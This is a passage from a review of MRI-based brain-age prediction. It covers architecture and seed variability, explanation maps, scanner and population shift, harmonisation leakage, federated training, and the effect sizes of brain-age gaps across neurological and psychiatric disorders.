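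Each person had five predictions, one per architecture. These are not independent, because large ventricles, for example, will probably raise all five. Dular and Špiclin therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each person their own baseline (the random effect) and estimates the effects of age, disease and architecture across everyone (the fixed effects). It also estimates interactions, such as whether the effect of a disease depends on the architecture. The MAE in the table comes from healthy people held out of the training data, and the other columns give each group's average gap.

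| Architecture | MAE (years) | Alzheimer's dementia | MCI | Parkinson's disease | Sleep apnoea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D VGG | 3.72 | 6.30 | 2.13 | 1.80 | 0.25 |
| 3D VGG | 2.96 | 5.96 | 2.59 | 1.83 | 0.25 |
| RelationNet | 3.06 | 5.92 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
| ResNet | 2.91 | 5.54 | 2.19 | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| SFCN | 3.25 | 6.48 | 2.16 | 1.30 | 1.59 |

The dementia and MCI results change little with the choice of architecture. Every architecture gave a clear gap in Alzheimer's dementia, between 5.54 and 6.48 years, and a gap of 2.13 to 2.59 years in MCI. The 95 per cent interval around each average is about ±1.2 years, wider than the differences between architectures.

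The choice of architecture affected the results for both Parkinson's disease and sleep apnoea, but only in sleep apnoea did the gaps differ significantly between architectures. In the group of 58 Parkinson's patients, the gap was statistically significant in every architecture except ResNet, whose interval of −0.03 to 2.41 years was nearly the same as SFCN's, 0.08 to 2.52. The mixed-effects model found no significant difference between architectures for this disease. In sleep apnoea, SFCN's gap of 1.59 years differed significantly from all the others, which were close to zero. Dular and Špiclin note that earlier research has linked sleep apnoea to higher brain age, but they consider SFCN's result a possible false positive. SFCN also gave the largest gap in diabetes, 2.13 years against 0.79 to 1.26 for the rest. A team that used only SFCN would have reported an effect of sleep apnoea on brain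 age that none of the other four architectures showed.

Models with similar average gaps can also disagree more at the ends of the age range. In Alzheimer's dementia, the gap fell by 0.47 years per year of age with 3D VGG and by 0.66 with SFCN. The two models' gaps differ by about half a year for patients of average age, but by about two years for a 65-year-old. Part of the fall is ordinary age bias, which Dular and Špiclin chose not to correct. But the fall was much steeper than in the healthy UK Biobank volunteers, and they suggest this may be because people with severe disease are less likely to reach old age.

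Dular and Špiclin trained 25 networks but published gaps only from five averages, which hide the variation between seeds. The confidence intervals account for the choice of people but not for the randomness of training. If seed noise were 2 years per person, the Parkinson's gap would vary by about 0.27 years between single networks and 0.12 years between ensembles of five. Even a shift of 0.12 years could move ResNet's lower limit from −0.03 to above zero, or SFCN's from 0.08 to below zero. Many brain-age studies use only one trained network.

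### Transformers and convolutional networks

Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?*, looked for differences between the two architectures and found almost none. A convolutional network (CNN) builds its features by sliding small filters over neighbouring voxels, while a transformer divides the image into patches and can directly combine information from distant ones. One design might therefore rely mainly on the ventricles and the other on the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. If high blood pressure shrinks the hippocampus, as some research suggests, only the model relying on it would give these patients a larger gap.

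The team trained three models, a convolutional ResNet and the transformers SwinT and sViT, on scans from 27,538 people in UK Biobank. They trained each model six times, with different starting weights and scan orders. The mean absolute error was 2.66 years for ResNet, 2.67 for SwinT and 3.02 for sViT. All three estimated larger brain-age gaps for people with epilepsy, Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis, alcohol use disorder, bipolar disorder and psychotic disorders than for matched controls. For each disease, Cohen's d differed between architectures by no more than about one standard error. The results do not cover Alzheimer's disease.

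Siegel and colleagues also report that predicted ages correlated at 0.91 or more between architectures. The formula above converts these figures into approximate correlations between corrected gaps, using each model's R² in healthy people.

| Comparison | Correlation of predicted ages | Approximate correlation of corrected gaps |
|---|---|---|
| SwinT, retrained | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ResNet, retrained | 0.96 | 0.79 |
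| sViT, retrained | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| SwinT and ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| SwinT and sViT | 0.91 | 0.59 |

Agreement between the architectures is good for groups but only moderate for individuals. The figures for ResNet imply a spread between seeds of about 1.4 years per person, close to what Jonsson and colleagues found and about as large as the error from scanning someone twice. If a hospital replaced its model with a retrained copy between a patient's two visits, the retraining alone could change the patient's brain-age gap by almost four years.

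These results are compatible with those of Dular and Špiclin, who also found agreement for most diseases. Siegel and colleagues had more than ten times as much training data and tested on people from the same study, scanned in the same way. Both differences probably make models agree more closely. They acknowledge that testing three architectures cannot prove that differences never arise, and they see ensembles as the solution to the variation between seeds.

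### Different measurements from the same scans

Changing the measurements that go into a model can matter more than changing the seed. In *A Cautionary Tale of Self-Supervised Learning for Imaging Biomarkers*, Reynolds, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained three linear models on the same 4,000 UK Biobank participants. One used FreeSurfer's thickness and volume measurements. Another used features from SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same image. The third used their own method, R-NCE, which learns to reproduce the FreeSurfer measurements and is then trained to find further information in the scan.

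The MAEs in 26,815 other people were 4.56, 4.65 and 4.05 years. The gaps from FreeSurfer and SimCLR correlated at only 0.54, although their MAEs differed by less than a tenth of a year. R-NCE correlated at 0.67 with SimCLR and 0.76 with FreeSurfer, whose measurements it had learned to reproduce. If gaps are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.54 means that only about a third of the people in the top tenth of gaps on one measure are also in the top tenth on the other.

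Random noise cannot explain all of this disagreement. Genetic differences accounted for 37 to 42 per cent of the variation in each of the three gaps, so each gap reflects real differences between people. The gaps seem to reflect partly different things, and averaging them would not show which one best reflects brain ageing.

### Do explanation maps agree?

Researchers often support a brain-age model with explanation maps, also called saliency or relevance maps, which score how much each voxel contributed to the predicted age. A map that highlights regions known to age is reassuring, but it describes only one trained network, and training the same model again may produce a different map.

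Cho and Wallraven, in *Do pre-processing and augmentation help explainability?*, trained a ResNet on 1,452 scans with 100 different seeds under each of four conditions, with or without aligning the scans to a standard brain and with or without augmentation. They took maps from networks that had reached the same accuracy and counted the influential voxels that appeared in more than half of the seeds. Alignment increased this agreement considerably and augmentation increased it a little. Networks trained on aligned scans relied mostly on the ventricles and other deep structures, while those trained on unaligned scans relied mostly on the occipital lobe at the back of the brain. Cho and Wallraven warn against interpreting a map from a single model.

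To address this, Levakov and colleagues proposed in 2020 combining the maps from an ensemble of networks and from many people into one. Their combined map pointed mainly to the ventricles and other fluid-filled spaces. Later work with averaged maps has found broadly similar results. In *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, the public packages pyment and BrainAgeNeXt both gave the lateral ventricles the highest relevance in every dataset. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, which used ensembles trained on 1,855 people, compared relevance with measured features of each brain and found the strongest correlation, 0.69, with ventricle volume. However, in *A deep learning model for brain age prediction*, three convolutional networks had similar maps and a fourth had a more variable one.

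Averaging maps, like averaging predictions, removes differences between copies but keeps any error they share. Siegel and colleagues treated their maps only as supplementary evidence, and cited research in which some mapping methods did no better than a random ranking of features and others produced maps that barely depended on what the network had learned. Their maps were similar for all three architectures even though the individual gaps agreed only moderately, so similar average maps do not guarantee similar gaps. A map averaged over healthy people also does not explain why one patient's gap is high.

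Newer methods combine several training runs when explaining a model's predictions. In *XAI-REFINE*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on functional MRI from 613 older adults with five seeds and derived specific claims from its behaviour, such as that a certain brain connection raises the predicted age. They then checked the claims on new people and newly trained networks. Only 11 per cent of claims from a single run held up, against 45 per cent of claims that combined several runs. The figure rose to 65 per cent under their full procedure, which also discards claims that fail when the researchers alter the relevant feature. Discarding claims cannot explain the whole increase, because the number that held up also rose, from about 14 of 32 to about 19 of 29. The 65 per cent matches the score of the final model, which the team had retrained to fit published findings about the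 brain.

Those networks were also weak age predictors, which may make their explanations less stable than those of a good structural model. The original network had an MAE of 4.5 years, compared with about 5 for guessing the average age for everyone. All the claims based on ridge regression, a linear method that reaches the same weights on every run, were confirmed, but its MAE was 5.8 years.

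## Using a model on new scanners and new populations

When researchers use a model at another hospital, the scans and the people scanned differ from those in its training data. They call any such difference a dataset shift. Four kinds matter most for brain age.

- **Scanner and protocol.** Manufacturer, field strength and sequence settings all alter the brightness and contrast of an image.
- **Age range.** Pyment's training data, for example, come mostly from people aged about 20 and people between 50 and 70, so an 85-year-old is unfamiliar territory.
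- **Population.** Ancestry, education, income and general health differ between countries and between studies. Volunteers for research scans are often healthier than the patients a clinic sees.
- **Preprocessing.** DeepBrainNet's developers removed the skull from each image with a program called MASS. Later users who cannot obtain it have to substitute another.

Moving a model usually changes several of these at once. *Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction* (2026), which compares six functional MRI collections, warns against attributing a loss of accuracy between them to the scanners, because the collections differ as much in their participants as in their scanners.

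### How a shift becomes a false finding

Suppose two hospitals contribute to a study, and one has a scanner that adds 2 years to every predicted age. That hospital supplies 80 per cent of the patients but only 50 per cent of the controls. Even if the disease has no effect on the brain, the groups will differ:

patients' average gap = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 years

controls' average gap = 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 year

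The 0.6-year difference comes entirely from the scanner. Recruiting more people would narrow the confidence interval around the biased estimate but would not remove the bias.

Real offsets can be much larger than 2 years. In *Contributing factors to advanced brain aging in depression and anxiety disorders*, the ENIGMA model overestimated the ages of healthy controls by 8.18 years on average. The sample's measured cortex was thinner than that of healthy people of the same age scanned for ENIGMA's training data, and ENIGMA relies mostly on thickness. In the two-hospital example, an 8.18-year offset would create a false difference of about 2.5 years, twice the average MCI gap that Sihag and colleagues found.

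Dementia research has the same problem, usually on a smaller scale. *Brain age gap, dementia risk factors and cognition in middle age* reports that the brain-age gap differed significantly between scanning sites among 552 people. *Advanced structural brain aging in preclinical autosomal dominant Alzheimer disease*, a study of families with an inherited form of the disease, found differences between sites and between scanner models in its comparison group, though only a few sites and scanners accounted for them.

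### Four public models on four new datasets

Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce tested how well public packages generalize in *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* (2026). They ran ENIGMA, DeepBrainNet, pyment and BrainAgeNeXt on 1,634 people from the third phase of ADNI, an Argentine study of long COVID, a Canadian sample aged 20 to 86 and a Polish sample of young adults. ADNI supplied most of the people, so for the overall MAE they drew 47 cognitively normal people from each dataset and averaged the results over 20 draws. The last two columns of the table use all the cognitively normal people.

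| Model | Published MAE (years) | MAE on the new data | Average gap, ages 20–29 | Average gap, ages 80–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA | 6.7 | 12.4 | +14.3 | −18.3 |
| DeepBrainNet | 4.1 | 6.2 | +8.6 | −8.4 |
| pyment | 3.9 | 3.9 | +1.8 | −6.9 |
| BrainAgeNeXt | 2.8 | 3.7 | −1.3 | −4.4 |

Only pyment matched its published error. BrainAgeNeXt had the lowest mean absolute error overall but came close to its published error only in the Polish sample, whose ages resemble those in its training data.

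Age bias accounts for much of the difference between collections. ENIGMA underestimated the ages of healthy ADNI volunteers by 13.6 years and overestimated those of the young Poles by 12.6. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce fitted a regression that allowed for age and concluded that the dataset itself then made no significant difference. But in their results, ENIGMA's gaps at the average age of the whole sample were still 5.7 years higher in ADNI than in the Canadian sample, and for every package the slope of the gap against age differed in at least one collection.

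The data also make it hard to separate age from dataset. Nobody in the Polish sample was over 35 and no ADNI volunteer was under 51, so the regression has to extrapolate. All the scans came from 3-tesla machines with broadly similar protocols, so the result does not contradict the large differences between machines that Bos and colleagues found.

Part of the negative gap in ADNI may be real. When Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce compared brain volumes with published norms for age and sex, the healthy ADNI volunteers had smaller ventricles than average and well-preserved grey matter. ADNI screens its controls strictly, so those who pass may have unusually healthy brains. A model trained on them would make typical brains look older than they are.

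All four packages gave higher gaps in Alzheimer's dementia than in healthy ADNI volunteers. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce consider the gap useful for comparing matched groups, because both groups share the age bias and it largely cancels, but they do not think it is ready for use in individuals. Healthy people in their eighties have an average pyment gap of −6.9 years, so an 85-year-old whose disease adds 5 years to the prediction would have an expected gap of about −2, which on its own would suggest a brain slightly younger than the person's age.

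### When a study replaces its scanner

*Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models* (Jirsaraie et al., 2022) used data from a study that scanned 167 children on a Siemens Trio for the first three rounds and a newer Siemens Prisma for the last two. DeepBrainNet's mean absolute error was 4.0 years on the Trio scans and 22.9 years on the Prisma scans. It overestimated ages on the Prisma scans, so a typical 17-year-old would have had a predicted age of about 40.

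The children were also older at the later scan, averaging 17.4 years rather than 11.6. But DeepBrainNet did almost as badly, with an MAE of 21.7 years, in 394 young people from another study that used Prisma scanners, whose average age was 13.8, so the change of scanner is the more likely cause. The new scanner had a different head coil and a shorter echo time (one of the settings that determine contrast), and the average brightness of the images more than tripled. A second model, which adds up many small decision trees, uses FreeSurfer measurements and so depends less directly on brightness. Its MAE was 3.4 years on the Trio scans, and 8.8 and 2.8 years in the two Prisma samples.

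Jirsaraie and colleagues then made two more variants of each model. Training DeepBrainNet only on people aged 8 to 21 cut its error on the children's Prisma scans from 22.9 to 4.4 years, and adding Prisma scans to the training cut it to 1.2. However, the slope of predicted age against true age fell from 1.55 to 0.43, so the retrained model underestimated most of the age differences between people. Ages in that sample had a standard deviation of only 1.5 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would also have given an MAE of about 1.2.

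The team measured consistency by how much each person's gap varied across a model's three variants. DeepBrainNet's variants agreed better on Prisma scans, and the tree model's agreed better on Trio scans. Only DeepBrainNet's variants disagreed more on poor-quality images. However, the team first rescaled each variant's gaps to run from 0 to 1, which hides any error that shifts everyone's gap by the same amount. DeepBrainNet could therefore appear consistent on scans where its error had ranged from 1.2 to 22.9 years.

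Everyone in these samples was between 8 and 22 years old, near the lower limit of the original models' training data, and errors in 75-year-olds may not be as large. Still, a change of scanner could affect a model's predictions at any age. *Contrastive Joint-Embedding Prediction for Representation Learning in Structural MRI* (2026) reports age errors by site, and every method did worst at the only 1.5-tesla site. For one model, adding more labelled scans to the training data reduced the errors at two 3-tesla sites, from 4.4 to 3.2 years and from 7.4 to 4.8, but raised the error at the 1.5-tesla site from 9.0 to 13.6, apparently because more data of the same kind can make a model more dependent on that kind.

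### Transfer to ADNI, to Australia and to EEG

Recent tests on dementia cohorts have found anything from almost no loss of accuracy to complete failure. Kan, Jones and Oishi (2025), in *OpenMAP-BrainAge*, trained a transformer on healthy people from ADNI and OASIS-3 and tested it on healthy Australians from AIBL. The MAE was 3.65 years on held-out North Americans and 3.54 on the Australians. For most of the other networks they retrained for comparison, the MAE rose by 0.14 to 0.61 years. However, AIBL's scanning protocols are similar to ADNI's, so this tested a new country more than new equipment. The Australians also covered a narrower range of ages, which makes the MAE look better, and the correlation between predicted and true age fell from 0.82 to 0.76.

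Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *A Two-Stage Multi-Modal MRI Framework for Lifespan Brain Age Prediction*, trained three existing model designs on five datasets that together cover ages from before birth to over 100, then applied them to healthy ADNI volunteers. The errors were 6 to 9 years for people over 65 from the training datasets and 36 to 58 years in ADNI. SFCN, the design that won the 2019 competition, had an average error of 45 years in ADNI, so its estimates for people in their seventies were somewhere near their thirties.

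Zhang and colleagues' own model had an error of 5.4 years in the same people. It first estimates which stage of life a scan comes from and then predicts an age within that stage, which limits the size of its errors. Its early training also included ADNI scans without their ages, an advantage the older designs apparently lacked.

Models that predict age from electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) have similar difficulties. Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAtlas*, compared 26 models that predict age from sleep EEG. The general-purpose EEG models transferred poorly to datasets that had different signals and ages and from which they had no labelled examples. The researchers also compared the brain-age gaps of people with cognitive impairment and healthy people of the same age. The best AUROC was 0.592. This is the probability that a randomly chosen impaired person has a larger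 gap than a randomly chosen healthy one, and chance would give 0.5.

### Ancestry and representation

Brain-age models learn mostly from White volunteers. Piçarra and Glocker (2023), in *Analysing race and sex bias in brain age prediction*, trained a ResNet on 1,215 scans from two British collections. Only one of the two records race, and it included 14 Black people. They tested the model on 42,786 people in UK Biobank, of whom 286 were Black. The average error differed by 1 to 2 years between ethnic groups and was highest for Black men. UK Biobank's scanners are nearly identical, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. Age may explain part of it, because the Black men in the test tended to be older than the White men, and the people in the training scans were much younger on average than those in UK Biobank.

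Piçarra and Glocker measured absolute errors, so their results show that the model was less accurate for Black people, but not whether it made their brains look older or younger. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce compared the gap itself among healthy ADNI volunteers, adjusting for age. Ethnicity had a significant effect for pyment and BrainAgeNeXt, explaining about 6 and 4 per cent of the variation that remained after accounting for age. Most of the significant differences involved Black participants. The effect was not significant for ENIGMA and DeepBrainNet, perhaps because their larger errors hid it.

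The same study found no link between the gap and years of education in either ADNI or the Argentine sample. This is weak reassurance because participants averaged 16 years of education in ADNI and 14 in the Argentine sample, so we can't tell from these samples how a model would behave in people who left school at age 11.

In other studies, ancestry changed along with other factors. *An Uncertainty-Aware, Shareable and Transparent Neural Network Architecture for Brain-Age Modeling* (2021) tested its model for ethnic bias on 179 people from Beijing and found an MAE of 8.39 years. They were all between 18 and 28, so guessing 23 for everyone would have been off by at most 5 years. The model clearly failed on this group, but ancestry may not be the reason, because the scanner, country and age range had changed too.

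Dementia cohorts offer little data for testing models in non-White populations. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce's ADNI sample included 954 White, 83 Black, 69 Hispanic or Latino and 17 Asian participants. *Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations* reports only 133 dementia cases among Black participants in UK Biobank and 152 among Asian participants.

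*Brain clocks capture diversity and disparities in aging and dementia* widens the evidence by including 5,306 people from 15 countries, seven of them in Latin America and the Caribbean. Some participants had MCI, Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. Using functional MRI and EEG, the team found that brain ages were more than 5 years older on average in the Latin American and Caribbean data. Social inequality, pollution and health disparities were among the strongest predictors of a larger gap. If hardship does age the brain, the difference between populations is a real finding that correction would remove. But a model that fits one population worse could produce the same difference, and no measurement of true brain age exists to tell the two explanations apart.

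### Subtracting a local offset

The simplest remedy is to scan healthy people on the local machine and subtract their average gap from everyone's:

corrected gap = raw gap − average raw gap of local healthy controls

The depression study corrected its 8.18-year offset this way. Franke and Gaser scanned 60 healthy older people at both 1.5 and 3 tesla and found that field strength affected the gap, so they recommend a similar shift when a study mixes field strengths. Dular and Špiclin used the same correction.

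In a study with one scanner, the subtraction leaves the difference between patients and controls unchanged. It helps when several sites contribute data, if each site has its own controls. In the two-hospital example, it would remove the false 0.6 years.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the offset. In the depression study, the controls' gaps had a standard deviation of 7.27 years, so the average of 20 such controls would have a standard error of 7.27/√20, or 1.6 years, and a 95 per cent margin of more than 3 years either way. A small hospital with that many controls would introduce the same error into every patient's corrected gap. The controls also have to be similar in age to the patients, since the offset can differ between ages 50 and 80. If the controls are unusually healthy, as ADNI's appear to be, ordinary people's brains will seem old for their age.

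Nor does subtracting a constant make the predictions more precise. After correction, the MAE in the depression study's controls was still 5.97 years.

### Harmonisation

Harmonisation tries to remove site differences from the brain measurements before the model uses them. The most common method, ComBat, came from genetics, where laboratories process samples in batches. For each measurement, such as the thickness of one region, it estimates how far each site's values are shifted and how much more or less they vary:

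harmonised value = (measured value − expected value − site shift) / site spread + expected value

ComBat computes the expected value from a regression on the covariates that the researcher wants to preserve, usually age and sex. It removes any other difference between sites as a site effect.

Harmonising all the scans together with ComBat is a safe way to prepare data for a group comparison if the sites have similar people. But if a researcher does this before splitting the data into training and test sets for machine learning, the test scans influence the estimated site shifts, as do the test ages if age is a covariate. The model's accuracy then comes out too high. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, which used scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites and simulated data, found this inflation and showed in the simulations that it is worst when each site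 is small. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* sets out the proper order, which is to estimate ComBat's parameters from the training data alone and then apply them to the test data. ComBat has no parameters for a hospital that was absent from the training data, so someone must first collect a set of scans there to estimate them.

The other danger arises when site and diagnosis are correlated. Suppose a disease adds 5 years to the gap and neither of two scanners has any effect. The scanners are at two hospitals of equal size, and patients make up 90 per cent of the people at one and 10 per cent at the other. The hospitals' average gaps are then 4.5 and 0.5 years. A correction method that ignores diagnosis treats the 4-year difference as a scanner effect and shifts the gaps at each hospital by 2 years, so that both average 2.5. The patients'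 average falls to 3.4 years, the controls' rises to 1.6, and the estimated disease effect shrinks from 5 years to 1.8.

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) demonstrated both problems with real scans in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*. For age prediction, they selected 118 healthy people from each of four collections so that the age ranges did not overlap. One collection supplied people aged 19 to 26, another people aged 27 to 40, and so on. For dementia, they took 100 people with MCI or dementia and 10 controls from one ADNI site, and 10 patients and 100 controls from another. They then repeated each test with ages or diagnoses balanced across sites.

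| Harmonisation | Age MAE, ages differ by site | Age MAE, balanced | Dementia AUROC, diagnosis differs by site | Dementia AUROC, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 6.31 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| All data, before the split | 3.82 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Training data, age or diagnosis preserved | 4.28 | 6.15 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Training data, age or diagnosis not preserved | 15.93 | 6.04 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

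The second and third rows look best in the unbalanced tests, but both use the test participants' true ages or diagnoses, which the model is supposed to predict. The last row avoids this leak but loses most of the signal. When age was tied to site, ComBat removed the effects of age along with the scanner effects, and the model predicted the average age for everyone. The first row is also suspect, because its AUROC drops from 0.81 to 0.71 in balanced data, which suggests that the classifier was partly recognising the site.

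Nieto and colleagues propose a way round this called PrettYharmonize. It harmonises each test scan several times, assuming a different age or diagnosis each time, and uses a second model trained to combine the resulting predictions. Without using the true ages, it had an MAE of 4.12 years in the unbalanced test, but 6.31 years in the balanced one, the same as with no harmonisation. None of the methods helped much when the sites were balanced.

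The inherited Alzheimer's study applied ComBat to the predicted ages while preserving mutation status, expected years to onset and several other variables, and the differences between sites and scanners in its comparison group disappeared. The research team could preserve mutation status because it already knew who carried the mutation. A clinic using the gap to help diagnose a patient can't preserve the diagnosis in the same way because it doesn't yet know what the diagnosis is.

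Newer methods harmonise the image itself. In *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) trained a network to separate anatomy from contrast, using the scanner settings stored with each image. They tested it on images of the same people taken on different scanners. Harmonisation removed much of the scanner-specific information, reducing another algorithm's accuracy at identifying the site from 0.79 to 0.42, and preserved the anatomy that carries age information. But it did not make the brain-age estimates more accurate, as the MAE was 8.80 years before harmonisation and 8.89 after.

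### Training on other people's data

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small number of scans from the new setting. Jirsaraie and colleagues' experience with the Prisma scans shows how it can help and where it can mislead. Privacy rules often prevent a hospital from obtaining the original training data. *Semi-supervised Deep Transfer for Regression without Domain Alignment* (2025) describes adapting a UK Biobank model to 188 older Indians without access to any UK Biobank scans. A team has to set aside part of such a small sample for testing, and the fine-tuned model's gaps are no longer comparable with the original's.

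Training on a wider range of scanners and people avoids the need for a separate version of the model at each hospital. Pyment, which was trained on 21 datasets, kept its published accuracy when Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce tested it, but they note that the four packages in their test differ in too many ways to credit the training data alone. Diverse training data may not remove every difference between groups. In *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, which predicted behaviour and not age, training only on African Americans improved accuracy for African Americans, but not to the level for White Americans. *Derivation of machine learning brain aging biomarkers* used 40,414 functional MRI scans, but its measure of accelerated ageing still showed signs of ethnic bias, and the team tried eleven ways to correct it.

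Federated training lets hospitals train a model together without sharing scans. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the updated weights to a central server. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more scans, and sends the result back for another round. Roca, Tommasi and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for MRI-based BrainAGE*, tested this with 1,674 stroke patients from 16 French hospitals. Pooling all the scans gave the most accurate predictions, and federated training was consistently more accurate than training at a single hospital.

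The hospitals had patients of similar ages, so the study did not test a shift in age, one of the hardest kinds of shift. The model also learned from stroke patients rather than healthy people, so a positive gap in that study means a brain looks old for a stroke patient.

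## Comparing patients with healthy people

Most claims for the brain-age gap rest on case-control studies. Researchers collect scans from people who already have a diagnosis (the cases) and from healthy people of similar age and sex (the controls), run the same brain-age model on all the scans, and compare the two groups' average gaps. These studies are quick and cheap, because archives such as ADNI already hold the scans and nobody has to wait for volunteers to fall ill. But patients and controls can differ in many ways besides the disease, and anything that changes the scan can change the gap.

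### Nine disorders in one study

The largest recent example is *Brain aging patterns among nine neurological disorders* (Liang, Pearlson and colleagues, 2026), published in PLOS Medicine in July. The study used structural MRI from 45,900 healthy people and 2,698 patients. It used 43,202 of the healthy people only to train the models, which left one control for each patient. The Alzheimer's result therefore compares 361 patients with 361 controls, and the MCI result compares 657 patients with 657 controls, all from ADNI.

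The team measured grey-matter volume in 1,016 brain regions. For each diagnosis they trained a separate model on healthy people in the same age range, 34,308 of them for Alzheimer's disease and MCI. They fitted the age-bias correction to the healthy training group and applied it to patients and controls alike. Finally, they ran a regression of the gap on diagnosis, with age, age squared, sex and scanning site as covariates, and converted the result into Cohen's d:

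d = t × (n₁ + n₂) / (√(n₁ × n₂) × √df)

Here t is the estimated difference between the groups divided by its standard error, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and df is roughly the total number of people minus the number of covariates. This d is the difference in units of the spread that remains after accounting for age, sex and site.

| Diagnosis | Patients | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's dementia | 361 | 0.97 | 0.82 to 1.13 |
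| Alcohol and tobacco use disorders together | 54 | 0.84 | 0.44 to 1.23 |
| Tobacco use disorder | 144 | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.96 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 155 | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.84 |
| Schizophrenia | 152 | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.76 |
| Bipolar disorder | 143 | 0.46 | 0.22 to 0.69 |
| MCI | 657 | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Major depression | 258 | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.46 |
| Autism | 484 | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
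| ADHD | 344 | 0.01 | −0.14 to 0.15 |

The order of the disorders barely changed when Liang and colleagues used different training data, coarser brain maps or three other algorithms, with rank correlations with the original order between 0.83 and 1. However, the order also roughly follows the patients' ages. The dementia patients were about 75 on average, the addiction and psychiatric patients in their thirties, and the children and young people with ADHD or autism between 11 and 15. The team suggests that older brains may be less able to withstand disease, but the study cannot separate the effects of diagnosis and age because each disorder has its own age range.

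*Common brain disorders are associated with heritable patterns of apparent aging* (Kaufmann, van der Meer and colleagues, 2019), a study of similar size, used the thickness, area and volume of brain regions and trained separate models for men and women. It found a d of 1.03 for dementia, 0.41 for MCI and 0.51 for schizophrenia, all within 0.06 of the 2026 figures. The two studies differ more on mood disorders. Bipolar disorder had a d of 0.29 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2026, and depression was below 0.2 in 2019 and 0.28 in 2026.

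Gaps measured in years vary far more between studies than these effect sizes do. For Alzheimer's patients in ADNI, Sihag and colleagues found an average gap of 4.66 years, while *Brain age prediction using combined deep convolutional neural network and multi-layer perceptron* reports 1.4 years in 172 patients. The standard deviation in that group was 3.6 years, so if healthy people average zero, d is about 0.4. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal, although the five architectures that Dular and Špiclin trained on identical data gave similar gaps in dementia.

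### What an effect size means for individuals

A d of 0.97 counts as large by the usual conventions, but the two groups still overlap a good deal. Suppose the gaps in each group follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and take that standard deviation as the unit. The controls' curve is centred on 0 and the patients' curve on d, so the curves cross at d/2. The area they share consists of the controls above that point and the patients below it. Each of these tails has an area of Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x:

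overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

For d = 0.97 this is 2 × 0.314, or 63 per cent.

A second conversion turns d into the AUROC, the chance that a random patient has a larger gap than a random control. The difference between their gaps has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because it contains the variation of both people. Hence

probability that the patient's gap is larger = Φ(d/√2)

For Alzheimer's disease this is Φ(0.69), or 75 per cent. The table also gives the share of patients whose gaps exceed a cut-off that only 5 per cent of controls exceed.

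| Diagnosis | d | Overlap | Patient has the larger gap | Patients above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's dementia | 0.97 | 63% | 75% | 25% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.53 | 79% | 65% | 13% |
| MCI | 0.45 | 82% | 62% | 12% |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 89% | 58% | 9% |

A brain-age gap cut-off that correctly classifies 95 per cent of healthy people would miss three-quarters of people with Alzheimer's dementia and nearly nine in ten people with mild cognitive impairment.

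Real gaps are not exactly normally distributed, and patients' gaps usually vary more than controls' do, but this makes little difference to the second conversion. With the averages and standard deviations from Sihag and colleagues, the probability is 84 per cent assuming equal spreads and 83 per cent allowing for unequal ones. The formula also agrees well with direct measurement. *Diagnostic accuracy of brain age prediction in a memory clinic population* (Persson, Leonardsen and colleagues, 2023) compared 110 people with dementia and 122 without in a Norwegian memory clinic. Its d of 0.59 implies an AUROC of 0.66, and the measured AUROC was 0.68.

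Because Liang and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and site, their figures describe a patient and a control who are alike in all three.

### A raised gap does not name the disease

In the 2026 study, MCI and bipolar disorder had almost the same d, and the d for people with both alcohol and tobacco use disorders was close to that for Alzheimer's patients. Several diseases outside psychiatry also raise the gap. In *Estimated Brain Age in Healthy Aging and Across Multiple Neurological Disorders*, Chai, Sun and colleagues applied one deep network to five neurological conditions and found average gaps of 10.3 years in multiple sclerosis, 6.5 in Alzheimer's disease, 4.2 in Parkinson's disease and 3.2 in small vessel disease, which damages the brain's smallest blood vessels. The standard deviation was 12.6 years in multiple sclerosis and 6.6 in Alzheimer's disease, so the larger average gap in multiple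 sclerosis does not mean a clearer separation from healthy people. Kaufmann and colleagues found a d of 0.74 for multiple sclerosis, smaller than for dementia.

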